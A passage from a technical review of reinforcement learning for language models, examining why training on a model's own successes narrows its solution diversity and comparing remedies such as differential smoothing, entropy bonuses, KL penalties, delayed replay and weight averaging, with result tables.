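| | 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

Training on successes raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 on all three tests. On MATH, the share of problems that the model failed to solve in 256 attempts rose from 3.1 to 8.8 per cent. Training on failures gave similar pass@1 without the drop in pass@256. GRPO, which trains on both successes and failures, had a pass@256 between the two.

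The MATH result deserves the most weight because the other tests are small. AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent is a single problem. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Some successes at large $k$ may therefore be accidents, although a real model doesn't guess uniformly.

Entropy followed the same order, dropping quickly in the model trained on successes, more slowly under GRPO, and hardly at all in the model trained on failures. The model trained on successes also answered the most training prompts correctly in all eight rollouts.

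A second experiment shows how training on successes can entrench a habit the model already has. Qwen3-4B can answer in a "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, or in a plainer mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the plainer mode to see whether it would learn to use the ability it already showed in thinking mode. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the thinking mode's 94.5 per cent, and GRPO did about as well. Training on successes brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three tests. The plainer mode already produced many correct answers, and the researchers believe reinforcing them suppressed the stronger behaviour.

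#### Why the two halves differ at all

Surprisingly, training only on successes and training only on failures lead to different models. Both are equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline from a 0/1 reward, with a baseline of 0 for successes and 1 for failures, and a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The differences in the table must therefore come from finite samples, from taking several steps on each batch, or from how the software weights the rollouts it keeps.

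A small softmax model shows how finite samples could cause these effects. Suppose A and B are equally good solutions that each have probability 0.45, failures have a total probability of 0.10, and each update averages over eight rollouts with a step size of $\eta$. When training on successes, each rollout that uses A raises the logarithm of the ratio of A to B by $\eta/8$, and each that uses B lowers it by the same amount. These changes cancel on average, but a typical update moves the log ratio by about $0.34\,\eta$ in a random direction. When training on failures, each wrong rollout raises the scores of A and B equally, so their ratio doesn't change.

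Training on failures also stops once the model stops failing, while training on successes keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions happen to come up. If A were already more common than B, both kinds of training would widen its lead by the same amount on average, but training on successes would add far more random variation. Large language models may behave differently, but the calculation gives a reason to expect more drift from training only on successes, even when its average update is no more biased.

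#### How robust is the result?

Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different training set of about 17,000 problems. Their runs used GRPO's advantages, and each kept either only the tokens with non-negative advantages or only those with non-positive advantages. The table shows the final entropy and two averages in per cent, one over five mathematics benchmarks and one over a programming test and an instruction-following test. Accuracy is averaged over 64 attempts.

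| Training | Entropy | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: pass@64 | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 |

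Training only on non-negative advantages produced the lowest entropy of all the methods tested. It doubled accuracy on mathematics and left pass@64 slightly below its original value, much like the result of Zhu and colleagues. The policy narrowed even though GRPO, unlike a plain filter, gives no weight to prompts that the model always solves and extra weight to rare successes.

But the entropy of 0.015 was only a little below the 0.018 that ordinary GRPO reached with four updates per batch. With one update per batch, GRPO ended at 0.118, so reusing each batch had removed most of the entropy even though the model was also learning from failures. Pass@64 on mathematics also fell as the number of updates per batch rose, while accuracy improved by less than one point.

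The run trained on failures alone kept by far the most entropy, but its pass@64 on the other tasks fell from 55.3 to 44.3 per cent, the largest drop of any method in the table. Pushing a model away from its mistakes spreads probability over many alternatives, and some of them may be useless outside the training domain. High entropy therefore isn't enough to show that a model has kept useful variety.

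Xiong and colleagues, however, found that training on some failures does harm. Their REINFORCE runs on the Llama model improved most when they dropped prompts on which all rollouts were wrong. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically, and they attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this. Training only on failures, by contrast, uses all of these prompts. The starting model may explain the disagreement. If it already favours good alternatives, as the Qwen models seem to on mathematics, pushing it away from errors moves probability toward correct answers. A weaker model may just move from one error to another. Zhu and colleagues recommend their approach for models with strong prior abilities.

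### Does imitation always narrow a model?

Skobelev and colleagues argue that imitation training doesn't always make a model repetitive, though text-davinci-002 might suggest that it does. They studied ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples from an outside source, such as people's survey answers. They divided the model's collision probability by that of the source. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as the source, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than it should be.

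They first fitted small models to two artificial languages with known probabilities. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes for each language, and found errors in both directions. They then fine-tuned four existing language models on answers from three large surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them toward 1.

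Their theory explains why both directions are possible. Let $p$ be the distribution of the source for one context, $q$ the distribution of a fitted model, and $b$ the average error $\mathbb{E}[q]-p$ over many independent fits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\sum_a\mathrm{Var}\big(q(a)\big)+\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a).$$

The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward repetition. The last term can have either sign, but it is negative when the model gives too little probability to the source's common answers, and it can then outweigh the others.

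None of these models trained on its own rewarded outputs, so the result doesn't show that more rounds of filtering would restore diversity. Imitation makes a model more like the examples it trains on. In reward-filtered self-imitation, those examples are a finite sample of the model's own successes, and no outside source supplies the methods missing from that sample.

If the model copies such a sample exactly, the average error $b$ relative to the current mix of correct outputs is zero. The remaining variance term gives the same drift rate as the resampling model. This error occurs once in ordinary fine-tuning, where more data from the source reduces it, but the loop repeats it every round.

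### How to tell luck from existing preference

The bandit results suggested a test of whether luck or existing preference decides which solutions survive: train copies of one model with different random seeds and see whether they favour the same ones. Agreement among a few copies is weak evidence of preference, however. If two equally reliable methods start at 80 and 20 per cent and only drift acts on them, five fully locked-in copies will all agree 33 per cent of the time. A more sensitive version of the test compares collision probabilities within and between runs. Suppose the methods start at 50 per cent each:

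| Outcome of training | Two answers from one run use the same method | Two answers from different runs use the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods survive everywhere | 50% | 50% |
| Luck picks a winner in each run | 100% | 50% |
| All runs favour the same method | 100% | 100% |

Pure drift doesn't change the average share of a method over many runs, so it raises the figure within runs but not, on average, the figure between runs. Even if one method starts out far more common, with shares of 95 and 5 per cent, the figure between runs should stay at its starting value of 90.5 per cent under drift. A clear rise would indicate a systematic pull, which could come from the gradient's bias toward common solutions, a real difference in reliability, or errors in the reward. Measuring how often each method succeeds in the untrained model would help to separate these causes.

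Experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues show that policies narrow, and sometimes which part of the training causes it. None of them compares the methods that different seeds end up favouring, so they don't show whether another run would have narrowed to the same solutions. The theory of selection bias predicts that runs would share some solutions and differ on others, since a common solution is more likely to appear in the sample.

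### What random rewards reveal

Experiments with random rewards come closer to isolating the effect of luck. A coin flip decides whether a rollout counts as a success, so the reward is unrelated to correctness. In GRPO, each rollout's advantage is then unrelated to its content and averages zero, so the expected first step on a batch is also zero, apart from any KL penalty. Any single step still reinforces some rollouts and discourages others, just as chance moves a bit that has no effect on the score in an optimisation algorithm.

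Training can improve a model even when the rewards are random. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) review the dispute over why in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Shao and colleagues first reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math and smaller, less consistent ones for other models. They suspected that GRPO's clipping caused the gains. With the usual limit of 20 per cent on the relative change in a token's probability, a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without being clipped, but clipping removes the incentive to push it below 0.72. A token at 0.01 can be clipped in both directions. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already does often.

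Chen and colleagues argue that clipping doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, and that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Others suspect that the models had memorised test problems. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen2.5. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave lasting gains.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters when random factors are held fixed. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of its first training stage and one from shortly afterward. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic questions, and coin flips determined the rewards. Both checkpoints then trained for 500 updates on the same answers and rewards. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new answers, coin flips and initial values for the trainable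 weights. Accuracy is the percentage of 200 other questions answered correctly.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, range over 16 runs | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.5–9.5 | +0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 1.5–80.0 | +4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.0–14.0 | +2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 10.5–57.0 | +13.7 |

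In the second row, runs that trained the same checkpoint in the same way ended anywhere from 1.5 to 80 per cent, which shows how much chance can matter. These runs used no clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for large gains.

The starting model matters as well, because the two checkpoints responded very differently to identical training material. A sample of answers that worked well for one didn't work especially well for the other. Calculated from the scores that Mao and colleagues list, the correlation between the two checkpoints' results across the 16 repetitions is only 0.13 when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers and 0.02 when both trained on the later one's. The effect of a random update seems to depend on what the model can already do.

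The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. Only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that, with answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more, counting both gains and losses, but the tests didn't confirm that it improved more.

Part of the change is also in how a model presents its answer. Some outputs solved the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented question. When the researchers scored only the text before the invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent and the later one at 14.5, whereas the later one had started higher under the original scoring. A single habit, such as stopping after the answer, can affect the score on every problem, which may be how a few hundred random updates produce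 such large swings.

Under this second scoring rule, the direction of change looks less random. In both sets of runs with the later checkpoint, eight of 16 runs gained more than ten points and none lost that much. Coin flips can't favour correct answers, so a consistent improvement would have to come from the model, the prompts or the way the updates work. But Mao and colleagues haven't validated the rule, and they use it only to check how much the results depend on the scoring.

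In another experiment, a later OLMo-2 checkpoint generated fresh answers throughout training with random rewards. It scored 20.5 per cent on the test before training. Of 32 runs on arithmetic questions, three gained more than ten points and 15 ended at 5 per cent or less. When the prompts were only random tokens, all 32 runs ended between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Adding a mathematics instruction and answer template to the random tokens made the results vary widely again, from zero to 68.5 per cent. Chance had a large effect only when the prompt elicited behaviour relevant to the test.

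Results also seemed to vary more with smaller groups of rollouts, as sampling theory would predict. Five of the 15 runs with four rollouts per prompt gained more than ten points, while none of the runs with eight did. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the argument behind BroRL that larger groups reduce the noise in each update.

Early gains often disappeared in these experiments, so the experiments don't show lock-in. In one test, Mao and colleagues gave five runs correct rewards for 50 steps, then random rewards. Two reached 78.5 and 90.5 per cent by step 100 but ended at 1 and 3 per cent. When rewards are random, a useful behaviour can later be lost by chance. A correct verifier keeps wrong answers from replacing it, but other correct methods still can.

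Correct rewards also made accuracy far more consistent between seeds. With four rollouts per prompt, all five runs from the later checkpoint in the table ended between 97 and 100 per cent. The checkpoint that started at 20.5 per cent did almost as well, with four runs at 98 per cent or more and one at 21.5 per cent. Runs with similar scores could still use different methods, which accuracy doesn't measure.

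In the runs by Mao and colleagues on random tokens with a mathematics template, two of the high-scoring runs differed greatly in how often they marked the final answer in the requested way. One did so in 89 per cent of its outputs and the other in 14.5 per cent. Random updates had evidently led copies of one model to different habits, both accompanied by high accuracy. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of solution types, but the habits concern the format of the answer, and the rewards were coin flips. Mao and colleagues didn't classify the reasoning, so their experiments leave open whether filtering with a correct verifier would lead different seeds to different ways of solving a problem.

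## What prevents the collapse, and at what cost?

Drawing more rollouts reduces the role of luck, and stopping training early gives a bias less time to build up. Other remedies change what the model learns from the rollouts it has. Each counters a particular cause of narrowing, but most lower accuracy, hurt performance on other tasks or add settings to tune.

### Learning from failures

A baseline weakens the filter's commitment to whatever succeeded first and lets failures contribute to the update. If the model samples a wrong output $a$ and training gives it a weight of −1, a softmax step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

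$$\Delta z_a=-\eta\,(1-\pi(a)),\qquad \Delta z_b=+\eta\,\pi(b)\ \text{ for every other output } b.$$

Training on failures raises the score of every output the model didn't sample, so some probability moves to answers it hasn't tried. Jin and colleagues use this to explain why such training keeps entropy high.

However, the update doesn't direct the freed probability to correct answers. Suppose the correct answer to a hard prompt has a probability of 1 per cent, one common mistake has 60 per cent, and 39 rare mistakes have 1 per cent each. With $\eta=1$, penalising the common mistake once raises the correct answer to 1.25 per cent. Penalising one of the rare mistakes instead lowers it to 0.68 per cent, because the common mistake rises to 73 per cent. The correct answer gains a little on average, but single updates are noisy, and a group with no success contains no evidence about where the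 probability should go.

This may be why the REINFORCE runs of Xiong and colleagues improved so much when they removed the prompts that the model always failed. Removing only the prompts that it always solved did little. Removing both kinds, a method they call Reinforce-Rej, kept entropy steadier and got slightly more reward. Its average accuracy was 0.1 percentage points above GRPO's on both the Qwen and the Llama model, and they report that it moved less from the starting model for the reward it gained.

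One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives all-failure prompts a weight of zero, yet it didn't raise the reward and pushed the policy further from its starting point. Reinforce-Rej also doesn't train on a prompt until the model solves it at least once, so it discards many of the rollouts on hard prompts.

Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, a gentler way to use failures. It multiplies the updates from tokens with positive advantages by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In one version, the model learns only from failures during the first half of training, and successes then gain weight gradually. Another version lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 otherwise. This adaptive version had the highest average accuracy on mathematics of the methods tested,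 45.7 per cent against 45.0 for GRPO with four updates per batch. Its pass@64 on mathematics was also higher, at 73.2 per cent against 71.3. On tasks outside mathematics, though, its pass@64 was lower, at 50.0 per cent against 52.5.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Penalising failures doesn't favour a rare correct answer over a common one. To stop common solutions from pulling ahead, training has to treat correct answers differently from one another. *Differential smoothing*, the method of Gai and colleagues, does this with the reward

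$$r_{\text{DS}}(a)=\begin{cases} r(a)-\gamma_p\log\pi(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is correct,}\\ r(a)+\gamma_n\log\pi(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_n$ are positive constants. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a rare correct answer gets a larger bonus than a common one, and a rare wrong answer gets a larger penalty. In the theory, $\pi$ is the starting policy. In the GRPO version, it is the policy that generated the rollouts, and the advantage takes the place of $r$.

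*Inverse probability scaling*, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, divides the reward by the probability of the outcome:

$$\tilde r(a)=\frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and fails with probability 0.5. Both answers start with a reward of 1. Differential smoothing with $\gamma_p=0.5$ and $\gamma_n=0$ raises the reward to 1.46 for A and 2.15 for B. Inverse probability scaling instead raises it to 2.5 for A and 10 for B. The table shows the resulting policies after one expected gradient step of size 1, and at the optimum with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$.

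| Update | A | B | Failures | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.65 |
| Gradient step, differential smoothing | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4.55 |
| Gradient step, inverse probability scaling | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2.20 |
| KL optimum, ordinary reward | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 4.00 |
| KL optimum, differential smoothing | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2.00 |

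At the KL optimum, differential smoothing gives each correct answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)^{1-\gamma_p/\beta}$. The ratio of A to B becomes $4^{1-\gamma_p/\beta}$, which is 2 here. If $\gamma_p$ equals $\beta$, A and B become equally likely, and if it is larger, B becomes more likely. But in a single gradient step without the penalty, the same bonus hardly helps, because the model still samples A four times as often as B. Holding the ratio at 4 would require a $\gamma_p$ of about 3.5.

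Inverse probability scaling cancels the difference in sampling frequency. The expected change in the score of outcome $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\Big(r_i-\pi_i\sum_k r_k\Big),$$

which is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.0 for the failures. The changes stop when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, in this case at 0.5 each for A and B.

#### Results for differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues tested their method, differential smoothing, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method beat one trained with ordinary GRPO by about 4 per cent at every $k$. On five mathematics benchmarks and several models, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.9 per cent and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 per cent. The 6.7 per cent gain was on AIME 2024, where it equals two problems out of 30.

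They also compared trained models with the untrained one at very large numbers of attempts. The table gives the difference in pass@k from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Attempts | GRPO | GRPO with differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

Ordinary GRPO eventually falls below the untrained model, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, while the smoothed version stays above it. In the middle of the range, however, ordinary GRPO does slightly better. Combining the bonus for correct answers with the penalty for wrong ones worked better than using either alone.

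The method needs almost no extra computation because GRPO already calculates the probabilities, but it adds two constants to tune. It also doesn't distinguish an unusual strategy from unusual wording. A rollout's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long or oddly phrased solution can earn a larger bonus than a short one that uses a rarer strategy.

Gai and colleagues offer a theorem to show that their differential smoothing reward gives at least as much accuracy and diversity as a bonus on all outputs. As printed, the inequality for diversity is reversed, because it gives differential smoothing the larger normalised variance among correct outputs, which by their definition means less diversity. This is probably a misprint, but the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

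Gai and colleagues describe another group's *unlikeliness reward*, also from 2025, as penalising likely solutions according to their rank in probability. The correction is therefore the same whether one solution is four or forty times as likely as the next. When Gai and colleagues tested both methods on Countdown and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differential smoothing did better at all values of $k$. They attribute this to differential smoothing's separate treatment of wrong answers, since the unlikeliness reward aims only at diversity and can reduce accuracy.

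#### Results for inverse probability scaling

Nobody can calculate the exact probability of an outcome that a language model can reach in many ways, so Sinha and colleagues estimate it as the outcome's share of the rollouts in a group, $\hat p$. They divide the reward by $\max(\hat p,\epsilon)$, where the floor $\epsilon$ prevents extreme weights. Without the floor, every correct outcome in the group gets the same total reward. For example, if correct outcomes earn a reward of 1, and correct outcome A appears three times among eight rollouts and correct outcome B once, each A gets 8/3 and B gets 8, so both outcomes total 8.

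An outcome that doesn't appear in a group gets no reward, which weakens the correction when groups are small. If A has probability 0.4 and B has 0.1, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation is left out, groups of eight raise the two scores by almost the same amount on average (0.375 and 0.372). The ratio of A to B then stays at about 4, while the exact result is 2.2. With groups of 32, the ratio falls to 2.3.

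Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have several valid answers, all of them known. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, which trains the policy to match the distribution of rewards. The table shows the percentage of the valid answers that each trained model produced, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
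|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a top view | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs that fit observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are the largest diversity gains of any remedy, and they are measured by counting distinct correct answers, which pass@k doesn't do. But they depend heavily on the settings. On the causal graphs, groups of four recovered only 17.6 per cent of the answers, barely more than GRPO. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the figure was 43.9 per cent for groups of 16, 25.6 for groups of 32 and 42.2 for groups of 64. The main result uses the best of the 15 combinations of settings tested.

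With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, the method also found 1,580 distinct candidate drug molecules above a strict reward threshold, compared with 418 for the established algorithm REINVENT.

Inverse probability scaling would not help with 48 × 25 if an outcome means the final number, because every correct rollout ends in 1,200. It would need a program to classify splitting, quartering and rounding up as different outcomes. Sinha and colleagues observed the same limit in their grid experiment, where the trained policy reached both goals but used only a few of the paths to each.

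Preventing collapse can also lower the average reward when rewards are graded. If one outcome earns 1 and ten others earn 0.1 each, the policy settles into producing the best outcome only 50 per cent of the time, and its average reward is 0.55. This problem doesn't arise with a 0/1 reward.

### Raising entropy directly

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi_\theta)$ to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. But the bonus also spreads probability over wrong answers.

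In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B start at 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the failures are 50 different wrong answers at 1 per cent each. In the simplified theory of Gai and colleagues, the bonus adds $-\gamma\log\pi_0(a)$ to the reward of every output. With $\beta=1$ and no bonus, the best policy succeeds 73 per cent of the time. With $\gamma=0.5$, the ratio of A to B falls from 4 to 2, but the success rate falls to 34 per cent, below the initial 50 per cent, because the wrong answers are rarer than A and B and so gain the most from the bonus. Differential smoothing applies the bonus only to correct answers, so it produces the same ratio of 2 with a success rate of 84 per cent.

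An entropy bonus should therefore work better on tasks where extra variety often leads to another correct answer. Gai and colleagues counted the distinct correct solutions per problem for 200 problems from each of four tasks, and measured how the bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
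| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The entropy bonus did better than ordinary GRPO on Countdown but worse on MATH500. An entropy *penalty*, which rewards the policy for concentrating probability on fewer outputs, had the opposite effects. This explains why some researchers recommend raising entropy and others recommend lowering it. However, four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than their number of solutions.

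The strength of the bonus is also hard to set. Jin and colleagues note that a large $\alpha$ can make entropy climb rapidly, while a small one has no effect. They tested an adaptive version that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient grows by a fixed amount each step while entropy is too low and shrinks otherwise. When the target was the model's entropy before training, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook that of the model trained without a bonus. A model can therefore become more accurate without an overall loss of entropy.

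#### Limiting the tokens that reduce entropy

A more selective approach leaves most of the update alone. If a small update changes the score of each token by $\Delta z_a$, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. In Clip-Cov, the update skips some of the tokens whose log-probability and advantage have a high covariance. KL-Cov instead restrains such tokens with a KL penalty. Clip-higher, which Xiong and colleagues tried on RAFT++, raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens with positive advantages can gain more probability.

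Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows each method's final entropy and its average score, in per cent, on the same benchmarks as their comparison of successes and failures.

| Training | Entropy | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: pass@64 | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
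| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 | 51.0 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |
| Random clipping of positive tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 19.8 | 51.9 |

Every method in the table raised entropy and pass@64 on mathematics, mostly with little change in accuracy. Clip-Cov did best. It solved 5 percentage points more of the problems in MATH500, so the evidence for its gain isn't limited to the tiny AIME tests. But on the other tasks, every method had lower accuracy and pass@64 than GRPO.

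The gains look smaller when the baseline is GRPO with one update per batch. Only Clip-Cov clearly exceeded that baseline's pass@64 of 74.4 per cent on mathematics, and no trained model exceeded its pass@64 on the other tasks. But with a single update, the model learns less from each batch of rollouts, which take a lot of compute to generate. Random clipping, which ignores the updates from a small random set of tokens with positive advantages, did nearly as well as the targeted methods, so choosing tokens by covariance may not be essential.

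### Staying close to the starting model

KL penalties in filtered fine-tuning go back at least to 2023, when Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences. Like RAFT, the method fine-tunes on the response that a learned reward model scores highest, for example out of 16. Mukobi and colleagues warned that imitation of the filtered samples alone could collapse the distribution, so they minimised

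$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the accepted samples. For a fixed set of samples, the exact minimum is a mixture:

$$\pi=\frac{\tilde p+\beta\,\pi_0}{1+\beta}.$$

Every output keeps at least $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of its original probability, even if the filter never accepts it. Suppose B goes unsampled and every accepted sample is A. With $\beta=0.25$, the new policy gives A 0.88, B 0.02 and failures 0.10. B can come up again because it keeps a fifth of its original probability, but the failures also keep a fifth of theirs. Restarting from the original model gives the same kind of lower bound.

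Mukobi and colleagues found that the penalty lowered the reward somewhat but made the model's outputs much less similar to one another, which they took as a sign that the model wasn't exploiting flaws in the reward model. Their method was also more stable than PPO. In sweeps over different settings, 85 per cent of its runs increased their reward, compared with 15 per cent of the PPO runs. This comparison is between two whole algorithms, so it doesn't measure what the penalty contributed.

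The optimum under the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, keeps correct answers in their original proportions relative to each other, so the penalty can protect existing variety but can't add any. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that REINFORCE with the penalty keeps these proportions when it converges, for a softmax policy with several equally good arms and one bad one. Without the penalty, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO end on a single arm with probability 1 if the steps are small enough.

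### Delaying self-imitation

Replay can speed up drift when the model has only a few successes to copy. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving mathematics problems. Under plain replay, the model overfitted to the few stored successes, its entropy collapsed, and it did not develop the habit of using code.

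Their method, SPEAR, introduces replay gradually. It maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,J_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\gamma$ starts low and rises during training. Early on, a separate reward for using tools encourages the model to explore, and this reward fades as replay gains weight. SPEAR also drops stored successes that are no longer impressive. A stored rollout counts only if it was above average when the model produced it and if its reward still exceeds the median of recent group averages. Finally, a version of covariance clipping keeps the most overconfident tokens out of the replay update.

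Qin and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AIME. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they started from a stronger version of GRPO with several known improvements.

| Model and test | Baseline | With scheduled replay | With the fading tool reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
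| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.0 | 56.9 | 60.1 |

Replay alone helped on the household and shopping tasks but slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2024. Qin and colleagues suggest that imitating solutions with many tool calls made the model's interactions too long and destabilized training. The score of 90.6 needs checking because all seven ALFWorld figures in its row of their table also appear in the row for a different model and algorithm.

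SPEAR's gains are smaller when the baseline is better. Adding it to the stronger version of GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent on ALFWorld and from 80.5 to 84.8 per cent on WebShop. Qin and colleagues estimate that SPEAR adds 10 to 25 per cent to the computation in theory but little to the actual running time.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the delay, because the comparison with plain replay changed both the schedule and the covariance clipping, and the table separates replay only from the tool reward. The tests also measure success rather than the number of different solutions, so the evidence about lock-in is limited to entropy. Qin and colleagues add that when tools are unreliable, a sparse reward can't separate good decisions from lucky ones, and SPEAR would then replay both.

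### Averaging early and late weights

A developer can also try to recover variety after training. Dang and colleagues took a model's weights from early in fine-tuning, $w_0$, and from a later point, $w_t$, and averaged them number by number:

$$w=\tfrac12\,w_0+\tfrac12\,w_t.$$

The technique, called WiSE-FT, originally combined a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version to make it more robust to unfamiliar data. Dang and colleagues applied it to supervised fine-tuning, in which models with 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters imitated worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten epochs (passes over the data). Pass@1 improved throughout training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and fell. The 2-billion-parameter model also used fewer distinct sequences of calculations on each problem, which is direct evidence that it was losing solution methods, not just ways of wording them.

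Averaging the late weights with those from the first epoch almost completely restored pass@k. With suitable proportions, the averaged model beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early one on pass@k. On MATH500, with one answer selected from many attempts by majority vote or a learned scorer, the averaged 2-billion-parameter model did 5 to 7 per cent better than the last checkpoint.

Cheaper alternatives involved a trade-off. Stopping at the best pass@k gave up accuracy, and so did sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. For two attempts, the trade-off follows from an exact formula. If $\rho$ is a problem's success rate, then across the test set

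$$\text{pass@}2=1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\rho]\big)^2-\operatorname{Var}(\rho).$$

A higher temperature made success rates more even across problems, which reduced the variance, but it also lowered their average. Weight averaging improved both.

An averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint, but the developer has to keep an early checkpoint that still has the missing variety. Dang and colleagues averaged checkpoints from supervised training, not from a loop of rewarded self-imitation. When they used the averaged model as a starting point for GRPO, it improved faster and with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint. This suggests restoring variety before the loop begins, while the model can still sample rare solutions.

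### Which remedies have competed directly?

Most comparisons stay within one family of methods, and they use different tasks and measures.

| Comparison | Remedies | Size of the models (billions of parameters) | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gai and colleagues | Differential smoothing, entropy bonus and penalty, unlikeliness reward, training on pass@k | 3 and 8 | Pass@k |
| Jin and colleagues | Clipping limits, adaptive bonus, covariance methods, reweighting of successes | 7 | Entropy and pass@64 |
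| Dang and colleagues | Weight averaging, early stopping, temperature | 0.5 and 2 | Pass@k and distinct calculations |
| Qin and colleagues | Delayed and plain replay | 32 | Entropy |

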